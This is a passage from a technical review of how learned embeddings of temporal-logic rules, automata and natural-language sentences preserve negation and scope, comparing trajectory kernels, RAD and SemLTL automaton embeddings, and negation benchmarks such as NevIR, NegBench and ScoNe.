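When each hazard has a 0.5 probability of occurring at each step, nearly every run violates both prohibitions, so "never enter the red zone" and "never enter the blue zone" look almost identical. The rules are easiest to tell apart when about half the runs contain a given hazard. This requires a per-step probability of 0.067 for ten-step runs, but only about 0.007 for hundred-step runs. A designer with many hazards and time windows would have to balance the sample for all of them, and this calculation does not show how.

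Statisticians who oversample rare events usually give each one a smaller weight afterwards to recover the original averages. Doing that here would undo the effect of oversampling, because the kernel is an average and reweighting would move it back toward its original value.

### How the exponential form treats opposites

The version of the kernel that Candussio and colleagues used to train their STL encoder adds one more step. They convert the cosine similarity c into

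K = exp(−(2 − 2c) / (2σ²)),

where a smaller σ² makes the score fall faster as two rules diverge. With their default of σ² = 0.2, this is exp(−5(1 − c)). (Bortolussi and colleagues print the exponent as −(1 − 2c)/σ², which would give identical rules a score above 1.) Applied to the truth-value similarities from the hazard example, the formula gives:

| Pair of rules | c | K |
|---|---|---|
| Identical vectors | 1 | 1 |
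| G¬p and ¬Gp, q = 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| G¬p and ¬Gp, q = 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Unrelated rules | 0 | e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.007 |
| φ and ¬φ | −1 | e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00005 |

The conversion is useful for rules that are close together, because it widens a gap of 0.19 to 0.62. But it shrinks the gap between contradictory and unrelated rules from 1 on the cosine scale to less than 0.007.

This nearly erases the information that φ and ¬φ are opposites, but it does not make a controller more likely to confuse them, because a score near zero still puts them far apart. Flipping every sign in a rule's raw vector gives the vector of its negation. In an embedding that reproduces K, the vector of ¬φ is almost perpendicular to that of φ, and so are the vectors of many unrelated rules. A function N may still exist, but it is no longer a sign flip, and a network would have to learn it.

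Bortolussi and colleagues used the exponential form because it made their predictions about three times as accurate as the plain cosine did. Lowering σ² would spread very similar pairs further apart, but it would also push more of the other pairs close to zero. At σ² = 0.02, the pair with c = 0.98 drops to 0.37, and the pair with c = 0.81 is indistinguishable from a pair of unrelated rules.

### A transformer trained to copy the kernel

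Computing the kernel for a new rule requires evaluating the rule on every sampled trajectory. For 2,000 formulas and 16,000 trajectories, this took Candussio and colleagues 49 seconds and 123 gigabytes of memory, while their trained transformer took about 2 seconds and 1.5 gigabytes. At 500 trajectories the two were equally fast, so the transformer's advantage matters mainly for large samples, which are also the most likely to contain rare hazards.

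The transformer turns each formula into a vector of 1,024 numbers, scaled to length 1. During training, a program computes the kernel score K for every pair of formulas in a batch. The loss for the pair is w(K − S)², where S is the dot product of their embeddings and the weight w grows with the size of the error up to a cap. The loss is no larger for an error that brings a prohibition closer to a nearly empty rule than for a harmless error of the same size.

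Candussio and colleagues generated 3.3 million formulas for training and testing. The table compares the encoder's scores on equivalent and look-alike formulas, given earlier, with its score on random pairs and with the kernel's scores.

| Pairs | Encoder's similarity | Kernel's similarity | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 0.966 | 0.997 | 0.034 |
| Random | 0.182 | 0.170 | 0.072 |
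| Look-alike | 0.308 | 0.225 | 0.112 |

The encoder clearly does more than compare text, since it puts look-alikes much further apart than equivalent formulas with different wording. But wording still has some influence, because the encoder makes its largest errors on look-alikes and, on average, places them closer together than the kernel does. The error on random pairs is ten times the entire difference between "unrelated" and "contradictory" on the exponential scale, so the encoder can't reliably reproduce the little information about opposition that the kernel retains.

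The look-alike test also leaves out the hardest cases, pairs of rules that differ only on rare trajectories, because Candussio and colleagues kept a pair only if its kernel similarity was below 0.7. With the truth-value scores above, G¬p and ¬Gp would pass this filter at q = 0.01 but not at q = 0.001, where they score 0.91.

A rough calculation shows that the encoder would have difficulty separating G¬p from ¬Gp when hazards are rare. Its average score for equivalent rules, 0.966, corresponds to c = 0.993. On truth values, G¬p and ¬Gp reach that similarity when about one sampled run in 290 contains a hazard. If hazards are rarer than that, an encoder that copied the kernel perfectly would place the two rules closer together than this encoder places the average pair of equivalent rules.

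### What the training data changes

The starting formulas come from a random generator that can put any operator above any other. Unlike TeLoGraF's templates, it can therefore produce both G¬p and ¬Gp. Candussio and colleagues then made variants of these formulas in two ways.

Changes of structure were meant to preserve the meaning, and included inserting a double negation, rewriting A ∧ B as ¬(¬A ∨ ¬B), and replacing "always A" with "not eventually not A". They also included a step from φ to "φ until ψ", which is not an equivalence for arbitrary ψ, but the kernel similarity of 0.997 suggests that this step had little effect on the equivalent pairs in the test. Changes of meaning were numerical, shifting or rescaling the thresholds in comparisons and the time bounds on operators.

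No variant changes a formula's meaning by moving a negation past a temporal operator, swapping two operators or shifting a bracket. When a variant has its negations in different places from the original formula, the encoder is usually trained to treat the placement as making no difference, apart from the effect of any changed numbers. The loss compares all pairs in a batch, including unrelated formulas, so the encoder also gets evidence that structure matters. But a pair such as G¬p and ¬Gp, with the same threshold and time bounds, would appear in the same batch only by chance.

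The published tests include no score for GFφ against FGφ, or for any set of pairs that differ only in operator order. The average of 0.308 for look-alikes could come largely from formulas that differ in their numbers, so it does not show whether the embeddings separate G¬p from ¬Gp well or poorly.

In a further experiment, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a small network to predict, from each rule's embedding, the rule's average robustness over 1,000 trajectories and the share of trajectories that satisfy it. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on the kernel's own scores.

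| Quantity | Correlation, encoder | Correlation, kernel | Mean error, encoder | Mean error, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average robustness | 0.910 | 0.999 | 0.399 | 0.064 |
| Share of trajectories satisfying the rule | 0.947 | 0.994 | 0.062 | 0.023 |

The correlations are high, but the average errors are larger than the difference that the scope of a negation can make. At q = 0.001, 99 per cent of ten-step runs satisfy G¬p and practically all satisfy ¬Gp. That difference of 0.01 is a sixth of the average error with the encoder's embeddings and less than half of the average error with the kernel's scores.

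### Turning vectors back into formulas

If an embedding preserves a rule, it should be possible to recover that rule, or at least an equivalent one, from the embedding. *Towards Invertible Semantic-Preserving Embeddings of Logical Formulae* was an early attempt to do this for propositional logic. Its best network reproduced formulas over five variables exactly in 94 per cent of trials. However, the network worked from an embedding of the syntax tree, and the method did not scale well beyond five variables.

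Kernel vectors are harder to invert because many formulas share each one. *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data* (2024) describes a database that stores the kernel vectors of millions of STL formulas and returns a formula whose vector is close to the query. In *Bridging Logic and Learning*, Candussio, Saveri and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to write out a formula symbol by symbol from its kernel scores against 1,024 fixed formulas. They tested both methods on 3,000 formulas and counted the trajectories that satisfied either the original or the decoded formula but not both.

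| Method | Median disagreement | Third quartile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 9.1% | 18.0% | 48.3% |
| Transformer | 2.7% | 10.9% | 66.3% |

The transformer is better in typical cases but worse in extreme ones. A rule that disagrees with the original on 66 per cent of trajectories agrees with the original's negation on those trajectories, so for about one formula in a hundred, the transformer wrote a rule closer to the negation than to the original.

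The decoder also tended to write simpler formulas than the originals, which the researchers welcome because short formulas are easier to read. Safety rules call for more caution, because a decoder can drop a clause that matters on only a few sampled trajectories and still score almost as well.

Candussio and colleagues trained a similar decoder on the later encoder's frozen embeddings, for a quarter as long. The median cosine similarity between the robustness vectors of the original and decoded rules was 0.869, compared with 0.985 for the best decoder of kernel vectors. The shorter training may explain part of the gap, and information the encoder loses may explain the rest.

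Even the better median is a weak guarantee for a prohibition. With ten-step runs and q = 0.001, G¬p and ¬Gp disagree on only 1 per cent of trajectories. A decoder that turned "never enter the red zone" into "do not stay in the red zone the whole time" would therefore have a disagreement rate below the 2.7 per cent median.

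## Embeddings of whole automata

An automaton specifies what a rule requires after every possible sequence of events, whatever the rule's notation. The controllers described earlier break the automaton into subgoals before passing anything to the network. *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2024) introduced RAD embeddings, which instead encode the whole automaton as a single vector. The policy can then plan around later steps without interpreting temporal operators. RAD stands for "reach-avoid derived", which refers to the automata used to train the encoder.

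### From automaton to vector

In its current form, the method works as follows:

1. A program compiles the rule into an automaton and minimises it, merging states that behave identically from then on.
2. The automaton becomes a graph. Each state is a node marked as initial, accepting, rejecting or none of these, and each transition is an edge labelled with the events that trigger it.
3. A graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, passes messages backwards along the transitions. An automaton with n states gets n rounds, enough for information from every state to reach the initial one.
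4. The initial state's final vector is the embedding.

After each event, the program makes the current state the initial one, minimises the automaton again and passes the result to the network to encode. The 2024 version represented every transition as an extra node. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaced these nodes with labelled edges, which makes the graph much smaller.

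In each round, a node computes an attention-weighted sum of a linear function of its neighbours' vectors and edge labels. With equal weights, "reach b while avoiding a" and "reach a while avoiding b" would give the initial state the same sum, because in both cases it has an accepting neighbour, a rejecting neighbour, an edge labelled a and an edge labelled b. Further rounds would not help. The network can separate the two rules only by weighting the edges differently, for example by giving more weight to edges that lead to acceptance.

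### The correctness condition and the game that trains for it

Two automata are bisimilar if every sequence of events leads both to the same verdict. Yalcinkaya and colleagues call an encoder correct if it gives two automata the same vector exactly when they are bisimilar, a condition that combines separation and invariance.

All automata for one rule have the same minimal form, apart from the numbering of the states, and a graph network ignores the numbering. Minimising the automata first therefore gives equivalent ones the same embedding, and training only has to separate rules that differ in meaning. This approach requires the compilation time discussed earlier.

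It does so through a game for a single player, which is a second network trained alongside the encoder. A program draws two automata, A and B. The player sees both vectors and picks an event σ, and both automata process it. Each automaton scores 1 if it moves to acceptance, −1 if it moves to rejection and 0 otherwise. The player looks for events on which the scores differ. The encoder learns to make the distance d between the two vectors, each scaled to length 1, satisfy

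d(A, B) = max over σ of ( |r(A, σ) − r(B, σ)| + γ d(A′, B′) ),

where r is the score, A′ and B′ are what remains of the automata after σ, and γ is a discount factor below 1.

This avoids a weakness of embeddings computed from trajectories, which place two rules close together if the hazard that distinguishes them is rare in the sample. For example, the player can distinguish "reach b" from "reach b while avoiding a" by picking a, which makes the scores differ by 1 on the first move, however rarely a robot would touch a in practice. Later differences count for less, though. With a discount of 0.9, a disagreement that takes ten events to expose has 39 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, so a prohibition that starts late in a long task affects the vector less.

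### What the proof covers

Yalcinkaya and colleagues assume that the network is large enough to give distinct automata distinct vectors, and that training finds the best possible encoder and player. Under these assumptions, they prove that the encoder is correct and that the best policy reading its vectors is as good as the best policy reading the automata. They acknowledge that their training algorithm is not guaranteed to find this optimum.

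The proof also has a gap. It takes for granted that distances between vectors of length 1 can match the target distances exactly. Consider three tasks:

- reach a while avoiding b;
- reach b while avoiding c;
- reach c while avoiding a.

For any two of them, there is an event that completes one and breaks the other, so every pair has a target distance of at least 2. Two vectors of length 1 are that far apart only if they point in opposite directions, and three vectors cannot all be opposite to one another. An encoder could still separate the three well by placing them 120 degrees apart, at distances of 1.73. The theorem may therefore be true, but the published argument does not prove it.

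Another theorem states that a suitable algorithm can learn to follow all the automata in a given set in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the set. A transition table with ten states and ten events can be filled in 10^100 ways, so this bound is of little practical use.

The evidence for trained encoders is experimental. Yalcinkaya and colleagues trained on automata with at most 10 states, then looked for collisions among sampled automata, including some with 11 to 20 states. They found no two different automata whose vectors agreed to within 10⁻⁸. This is a weak test because a policy needs a much wider gap between vectors. Random automata also tend to differ in many transitions, so the test provides little evidence about minimal pairs.

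In *Tensorized Automata*, Balakrishnan, Trivedi and Chaudhuri (2026) provide an outside test. They trained policies with different descriptions of the task in XLand, a small grid world. All the tasks needed at least two events, and the policies had no memory.

| What the policy receives | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the task | 51.0% |
| RAD embedding of the original task, never updated | 51.6% |
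| RAD embedding of the remaining task | 70.9% |
| Their own embedding of the remaining task | 65.6% |

Policies given no information about the task still completed half of the tasks, so success rates in such environments need a baseline. The embedding helped only when a program kept it up to date. The difference between the two encoders was inconclusive here, but RAD did clearly better in the letter grid from *LTL2Action*, with 87.2 per cent against 70.2. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed that their own encoder gave some long tasks in that grid very similar embeddings. Further training separated most of these embeddings without clearly improving control, so poor separation was probably not the main cause of the gap.

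### Negating an automaton

Swapping the accepting and non-accepting states of a rule's automaton usually negates the rule. In *Learning Task-Conditioned Policies with Natural Language and Graph Embeddings of Formal Specifications*, Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2025) note that deterministic automata are closed under this operation. However, they use only automata that cannot leave their accepting states after reaching them, and this restricted class is not closed under the operation.

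The automaton for Fp ("eventually p") starts in a non-accepting state, "Waiting", and moves on p to a permanent accepting state, "Done". Swapping which state accepts should give the complement, G¬p ("always not p"). "Waiting" now accepts because p has not yet occurred, but p still leads out of it, so G¬p lacks the required permanent accepting state. ¬Gp ("not always p"), the weaker rule of the minimal pair, has one, which its automaton enters at the first moment without p.

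The same problem affects every rule except "true" and "false". If a rule is not already satisfied before anything happens, its complement accepts at the start. If accepting states are permanent, the complement then accepts everything. The function N that compositionality requires for negation therefore applies only to "true" and "false". The 2024 paper covers only conjunction and describes negation and disjunction as "straightforward extensions". That description is accurate for disjunction, which keeps accepting states permanent, but not for negation.

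The generator that produces the training automata starts from a chain of reach-avoid tasks, randomly redirects some transitions, makes accepting states permanent and minimises the result. If it were given the prohibition G¬p, making the accepting state "Waiting" permanent would turn the rule into "true", and the generator would discard it as trivial.

The 2025 correctness paper solves the representation problem by using three verdicts: accepted, rejected and open. Accepted and rejected states are permanent, and all other states are open. Negation swaps "accepted" and "rejected".

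| Rule | Accepting states permanent, two verdicts | Three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Fp | fits | open, then accepted on p |
| ¬Gp | fits | open, then accepted at the first moment without p |
| G¬p | does not fit | open, then rejected on p |

This swap also leaves the game's target distances unchanged, because it reverses the sign of both scores. An encoder that came close to those targets on a set of rules and their negations could therefore represent negation approximately as a rotation or reflection of the vectors.

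Training does not use this possibility, however. The 2025 encoder learned from the same family of automata, which is built around goals, and a task counts as complete only on acceptance, which G¬p never reaches. A prohibition appears only alongside a goal, as in "reach b while avoiding p", and lapses once the robot reaches that goal. "Avoid lava until you have the wood" has the same loophole. A designer could narrow it by adding an event for the end of the shift and instructing the robot to "reach the end of the shift while avoiding p", so that the prohibition lasts for the whole shift.

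### Conjunction without the product

To combine automata with "and", a program normally builds their product, whose states record the current state of every component. For k automata with n states each, the product can have up to n^k states. Five rules with ten states each could need 100,000 states, far too many for the graph network.

The 2024 paper avoids building the product automaton by adding an "AND" node. Each automaton keeps its own graph, and its initial state sends messages to the "AND" node, whose vector becomes the embedding. Five ten-state automata then need only 50 state nodes, plus nodes for transitions.

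The model must then learn how the rules interact. Suppose only one event can happen at a time and the rules are "reach a" and "reach b while avoiding a". Together they require b first and then a, but neither automaton contains that order. The rules "reach a while avoiding b" and "reach b while avoiding a" cannot both be satisfied, since whichever event comes first breaks one of them. Minimising the product of their automata would give "false", whereas the graph with the "AND" node contains two tasks that are each achievable on their own.

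Invariance is therefore no longer guaranteed. Dexter Kozen proved in 1977 that deciding whether some sequence of events satisfies every automaton in a list is PSPACE-complete. The result still holds if accepting states are permanent, because one can add an event that marks the end of the sequence. An encoder that ran in polynomial time and gave the vector for "false" to all impossible conjunctions, and only to those, would solve this problem.

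The learned node handles typical conjunctions well. Yalcinkaya and colleagues trained the encoder on at most five automata at a time, then tested it in a setting where the agent only has to pick events. The agent completed nearly all conjunctions of up to ten one-step reach-avoid tasks, and about 90 per cent of conjunctions of up to five tasks with up to five steps each. Replacing two automata with their product changed the embedding only slightly, which suggests approximate invariance. These results are averages over random conjunctions, so they do not measure how often the encoder recognises a conflict.

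Balakrishnan and colleagues use an alternating automaton, which has "and" and "or" built in, so a transition can lead to a combination such as "both of these states" or "either of these". A program compiles the automaton into Boolean matrices with 16 slots, each standing for a set of obligations that must all be met. The matrices track progress, and the policy receives learned vectors for the active slots. The researchers prove that the tracking is exact if the slots cover every situation that can arise, but the proof does not extend to the learned vectors.

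The test for each kind of composition used 30 unseen pairs of automata. When the program copied the formulas from the input, all 30 conjunctions and all 30 disjunctions within the size limit were exactly right. When a network assigned the alternatives in each formula, 25 conjunctions and 29 disjunctions were right. For conjunctions whose estimated size exceeded 16 slots, both versions got 6 of 30 right. A single wrong entry in a matrix can drop a prohibition, so five failures in 30 conjunctions is a high rate for a safety component, and copying is preferable.

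Alternating automata are also easy to negate, by swapping "and" with "or" and accepting with non-accepting states. The published tests do not include this operation. In the control experiments, acceptance ends the episode, so G¬p on its own would count as complete before the robot had moved.

### Automata against sentences

Yalcinkaya and colleagues also compared RAD embeddings with sentence embeddings from Qwen3, a family of language models. This required an English instruction for each automaton, which a language model wrote. A second call to the model translated the instruction back into an automaton, and a program compared the result with the original. If the two differed, the model received a sequence of events for which they gave different results and tried again.

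The agents moved around a grid of numbered tokens with instructions such as "go to token 2 while avoiding token 3". Some policies received the RAD embedding and others the Qwen3 embedding, and both embeddings were updated as the task progressed. Training used either 400 or 100 reach-avoid tasks. The table gives success rates. "Mutated tasks" are randomly altered automata from the RAD family.

| Training tasks and embedding | Training tasks | Unseen reach-avoid | Unseen reach only | Unseen mutated tasks |
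|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400, RAD | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 400, Qwen3 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 100, RAD | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 100, Qwen3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

With 100 training tasks, the Qwen3 policies did almost perfectly on those tasks but completed only 55 per cent of unseen ones. The sentence vectors must differ enough for a policy to memorise the training tasks, but the policies did not learn a general way to use them. With 400 tasks, they had not mastered even the training set after a million steps. Policies that received both embeddings did about as well as those with RAD alone.

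The comparison controls for the environment, the policy network and the amount of policy training, but not for the encoders' earlier training. The RAD encoder had trained on automata derived from reach-avoid tasks, the same kind used in the test, while Qwen3 is a general-purpose text encoder. The result supports using the automaton when one is available, but it does not isolate how sentence encoders handle negation, because a policy can also fail by confusing token numbers.

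The tasks were also very small. The automata averaged about three states, with a few reaching four, because the language model struggled to describe larger ones. Most tasks had a single step, so the experiment hardly tests nesting or long sequences.

### Automata whose states carry formulas

SemLTL, the method of Abate and colleagues, covers all of LTL, including bare prohibitions. It builds its embeddings from the formulas attached to each automaton state. Because its automata read infinite traces, an accepting state need not be permanent. For G¬p, the agent can collect a reward in the accepting state at every safe step and still receive −1 if it touches p.

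A program computes the state's features from its formulas, so encoding the rule involves almost no learning. The main feature is "trueness", a rough measure of how easy a formula is to satisfy. The program replaces each outermost temporal subformula with a fresh proposition and calculates the share of truth assignments that make the result true. For example, Fr ∧ FGy becomes a ∧ b, which is true under one of four assignments, so its trueness is 0.25. The policy receives the change in trueness that each possible event would cause.

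These changes separate the minimal pair:

| Rule | Trueness now | Change after a hazard | Change after a clear moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| G¬p | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| ¬Gp | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

The gap between G¬p and ¬Gp is wide, does not depend on how rare the hazard is, and requires no training examples of either rule. The features mark the hazard as harmful for G¬p and a moment without the hazard as sufficient for ¬Gp.

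Trueness does not reflect how temporal subformulas interact. Abate and colleagues give the example Fr ∧ G¬r, which is unsatisfiable but has a trueness of 0.25, whereas "false" has a trueness of 0. The features are therefore not invariant under logical equivalence.

To look further ahead, SemLTL adds a feature for each pair of propositions, which estimates how much one matters after the other has occurred. This estimate treats F and G alike, so the minimal pair can become indistinguishable when it is nested. For example, F(b ∧ F(a ∧ G¬d)) means "reach b, then a, and from then on never d", and a second formula replaces G¬d with ¬Gd. If a, b and d never hold together, both features have identical values for the two formulas, taken as written, until the robot reaches b. The values differ afterwards, but by then the robot may have chosen a poor route.

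Abate and colleagues tested SemLTL against LTL2Action, which encodes the remaining formula with a graph network, and DeepLTL, which lists paths through the full automaton. In the "local" tasks, the zone to avoid changes at each step, while in the "global" tasks it stays the same until the last goal. A dash means that the method did not choose any action within ten minutes.

| Tasks | Average automaton states | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
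|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter grid, local | 233 | 0.57 | – | 0.99 |
| Letter grid, global | 1,072 | 0.12 | – | 0.91 |
| Robot with coloured zones, local | 83 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Robot with coloured zones, global | 1,162 | 0.39 | – | 0.79 |

SemLTL built only five to seven automaton states per run on average. SemLTL and LTL2Action track the same remaining formula on these tasks, so most of the difference between them probably comes from how they encode it. DeepLTL did slightly better on the one family here that it could process.

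The evidence on permanent prohibitions (G¬p) is weaker. In training, they appear only alongside a goal that must recur forever or eventually hold forever, although the method could train on them alone. For infinite tasks, the reported metric is the average number of visits to accepting states. On "keep visiting blue, green and orange, and never touch pink", SemLTL averaged 13.2 visits and DeepLTL 11.3. A robot that makes twenty visits before driving into the pink zone raises this average even though it has broken the rule.

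## Sentence encoders and what the negation benchmarks found

People usually write safety rules in ordinary language, and many controllers pass that text to an encoder trained on sentences. The comparison of automaton embeddings with Qwen3 could not isolate how such an encoder handles "not". Researchers who study text search, image search and language models have tested negation directly, and the models mostly did poorly.

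### Why a sentence lands near its negation

An encoder trained on text learns what an expression means from the words around it. This relies on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that expressions that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) attribute encoders' trouble with negation to this assumption. "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" both appear in texts about pupils, lessons and buses, so an encoder places them close together.

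Many encoders then go through contrastive training, which tends to reinforce the problem. Each training example contains a search query, a passage that answers it and several that do not, and the loss is lowest when the query lies nearest to the right passage. The wrong passages are often the right answers to other queries, so nearly all of them concern another subject. An encoder can pick out the passage on nickel coins from passages on football and tax law by topic alone, so ignoring every "not" would barely raise its loss. Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2023), in *NevIR*, add that MS MARCO, a collection of search queries that many of these models train on, contains little negation.

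Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested recent encoders on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 ("different topics") to 1 ("completely equivalent"), a scale with no value for contradiction. A program negated one sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether the encoders placed the original closer to its partner or to its negation. The negation was closer in 23 per cent of cases among near-paraphrases, rated 0.8 or higher, and in 52 per cent among pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8. One encoder gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a similarity of 0.88 with a paraphrase and 0.96 with its own negation.

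The trajectory kernel has a similar weakness, because in sampled trajectories, as in ordinary text, the typical example does not depend on the negation.

### NevIR: two documents that differ by a negation

NevIR consists of 2,556 pairs of paragraphs that are nearly identical except for a negation. For each pair, crowdworkers wrote two queries, each of which only one of the paragraphs answers. The workers could not use any word that appeared in just one paragraph, so matching words does not help. A model ranks the two paragraphs for each query, and the pair counts as correct only if both rankings are right. Random ranking therefore gets 25 per cent of pairs right.

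A model that ignores the negation does worse than that. Any small difference between the two paragraphs' scores will usually favour the same paragraph for both queries. The model then gets one query right and the other wrong, and the pair counts as a failure. Scores near zero are therefore a sign that a model ignores negation rather than reversing it.

In 2023, no model that compresses each text into a single vector scored above 12 per cent. In *Reproducing NevIR*, Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with newer models.

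| Model | What it reads at once | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | one text | 8.1% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | one text | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | one text | 39.0% |
| MonoT5-3B | query and paragraph | 50.6% |
| jina-reranker-v2 | query and paragraph | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | query and both paragraphs | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | query and both paragraphs | 77.3% |

Size does not explain GritLM's lead among the single-vector models, because another encoder built on the same 7-billion-parameter language model scored 19.7 per cent. Van den Elsen and colleagues do not determine the cause.

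The large gap between models that read one text at a time and models that read the texts together matters for controllers because a rule encoder works like a single-vector text encoder. It must select what to keep from a rule before the policy meets a particular situation, just as the text encoder must select what to keep from a paragraph before any query arrives. Hashimoto and colleagues' LSTM controller likewise did much better once it could look back at every symbol of the formula.

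In October 2026, *Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues) retested NevIR in a more realistic setting, where the system first has to find the paragraphs in a collection. Its scores are not comparable with those in the table. A search that relied mainly on embeddings got 10.8 per cent of pairs right, and having the language model Qwen3-14B regrade the top twenty results raised this to 59.0 per cent. For 27 per cent of the queries, the language model gave both paragraphs the same grade, so they kept their order from the embedding-led search.

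The highest achievable score is probably below 100 per cent. Weller and colleagues report perfect human performance, but they tested only three people, who each judged ten pairs. In Bian and colleagues' human review of 76 queries, reviewers judged the two paragraphs equally good for 19. Of the 52 clear preferences that could be compared with the official answers, five differed from them. The best models may therefore be closer to human performance than their scores suggest, but labelling error could not plausibly explain scores of 8 or 10 per cent.

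### NegBench: images and captions

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark for models such as CLIP, which embeds images and captions in the same space so that matching ones lie close together. In the retrieval task, the model searches for images with a query such as "a beach with no people". In the multiple-choice task, it picks the correct caption out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. On everyday photographs, the best of the original CLIP-type models scored 39 per cent, and larger models did no better.

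*Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) splits one CLIP model's results by the form of the correct caption and finds a much larger failure than that average suggests.

| Correct caption | Photographs from COCO | Photographs from VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|
| "includes A" | 69.1% | 82.6% |
| "includes A but not B" | 39.3% | 59.0% |
| "does not include B" | 6.8% | 3.3% |

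If a picture shows a cat and the options include "does not include a dog" and "does not include a cat", a model that matches the nouns and ignores "not" will choose the second caption, which is false. The wrong captions in NegBench trigger this error, which is why accuracy falls so far below 25 per cent.

The same model appears to handle negation much better in retrieval tests. The share of searches in which it ranked the right image first fell only from 30.4 to 25.0 per cent when the queries contained negations. The likely reason, according to *Know-Thy-Not* (2026), is that an ordinary collection contains few images that match the query except for the forbidden object. Similarly, a robot can pass tests of a rule to avoid the red zone if the tests never bring it near the zone.

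Pokhrel and colleagues' repair leaves CLIP unchanged and handles the negation outside it. A small network finds the negated part of the caption. For "a kitchen with no toaster", the program matches "a kitchen" to the image and lowers the score if there is strong evidence of a toaster. For a caption that only denies something, such as "no chair", the basic version of the method computes

score("no chair") = 2c − e(chair),

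where e is the evidence for a chair and c is the level at which a chair is as likely to be present as absent. This reflects the score around c, much as STL negation reflects robustness around zero. The full method raised accuracy on the COCO questions from 24.8 to 82.4 per cent for another CLIP model, but it also used the competing captions to calibrate the evidence, which a controller with one rule would not have. Evidence about objects is also not enough for every negation. Detecting a bowl and a fruit does not establish that the fruit is not in the bowl.

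CLIP's vectors may contain more information about negation than these scores suggest. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports evidence of a direction in the embedding space that corresponds to negation, and uses that direction to steer CLIP without retraining. The standard similarity score adds up all coordinates, so a small difference along one direction hardly changes it. A policy network could learn to respond to that direction if its training rewarded this.

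### ScoNe: what the negation applies to

Finding out whether a model notices a negation does not establish whether it knows the negation's scope. Jingyuan She, Christopher Potts and colleagues designed ScoNe, short for "scoped negation", in 2023 to test this. Each question asks whether one sentence implies another, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The two sentences differ in a single word, one version being more specific than the other, such as "hammer" and "tool". The following examples use the same design:

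- "The robot touched a hammer" implies "The robot touched a tool".
- "The robot did not touch a hammer" does not imply "The robot did not touch a tool". The implication now runs the other way.
- "The robot, which was not new, touched a hammer" still implies the version with "tool", because the negation applies only to "new".

Other questions contain two negations that both apply to the word, which restores the original direction. A model that ignores every "not" or reacts to each one in the same way will fail some of these questions.

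RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two text encoders, solved the test after fine-tuning on many examples. The InstructGPT models of the time failed with most prompts, even when asked to reason step by step, but did well when the same problems appeared as short stories to complete. The InstructGPT results are dated, but the fine-tuning result still shows that transformer encoders can learn scope when their training data contain the right contrasts. But both encoders read the two sentences together, so the result does not show that a separate vector for each sentence would preserve scope.

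### Repairing text embeddings

Truong and colleagues tried to improve how a standard encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, handles negation. They had GPT-3.5 write four negated versions of each of 31,000 sentences, and two hedged versions with words such as "probably". They then trained the encoder to place each sentence close to its hedged versions and far from its negated ones. Its NevIR score rose from 8.1 to 40.6 per cent. The similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39. The first sentence also moved slightly closer to "There is no doubt that global warming is real", which contains a negative word but makes the same claim.

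The encoder's average score on ordinary search fell from 43.1 to 35.8, and it also became worse at grouping texts by topic. Truong and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data. Its NevIR score rose from 74 to 78 per cent, but its score on school arithmetic problems fell from 75 to 67 per cent, mostly because it made mistakes in calculations it had set up correctly.

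Fine-tuning on NevIR's training pairs raised a similar encoder from 11 to about 50 per cent in van den Elsen and colleagues' tests. It also ruined ordinary search, as the encoder ranked famous people above the person named in the query. Using a version from earlier in training limited the damage and lowered the NevIR score by only about one percentage point. The improvement did not transfer to ExcluIR, a benchmark of queries such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?", and training on ExcluIR did not help the encoder on NevIR. The encoder had apparently learned one way of expressing negation rather than negation in general. Gains transferred between the benchmarks only in a model that reads the query and document together.

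Cao's repair reweights the embedding's coordinates without changing the encoder. The cosine similarity of two vectors is a sum with one term per coordinate. For a sentence T, a paraphrase P and a negation N, let v_k be the average of coordinate k's term in cos(T, P) minus its term in cos(T, N). Coordinates with a high v_k help place the paraphrase closer to T than the negation, so Cao gives each coordinate k a weight proportional to exp(a·v_k), where a larger a favours high-v_k coordinates more strongly.

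Reweighting with 1,000 training examples raised the average accuracy of eight encoders from 59 to 75 per cent on a test that combines negations with antonyms, where random guessing would get 33 per cent. The information must already have been in the vectors, since the method only rescales their values. Weights learned from simple negations raised accuracy on that harder test by only 2.4 points. In the experiment on simple negations, agreement with human similarity ratings fell by about one point.

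Cao suggests applying the weights only to tasks where negation matters and using the original vectors for everything else. A controller cannot choose between the two, because "never enter the red zone" requires it to preserve both the prohibition and the zone. If an encoder separated "enter" from "do not enter" but blurred "red" and "blue", the controller could still enter the red zone.

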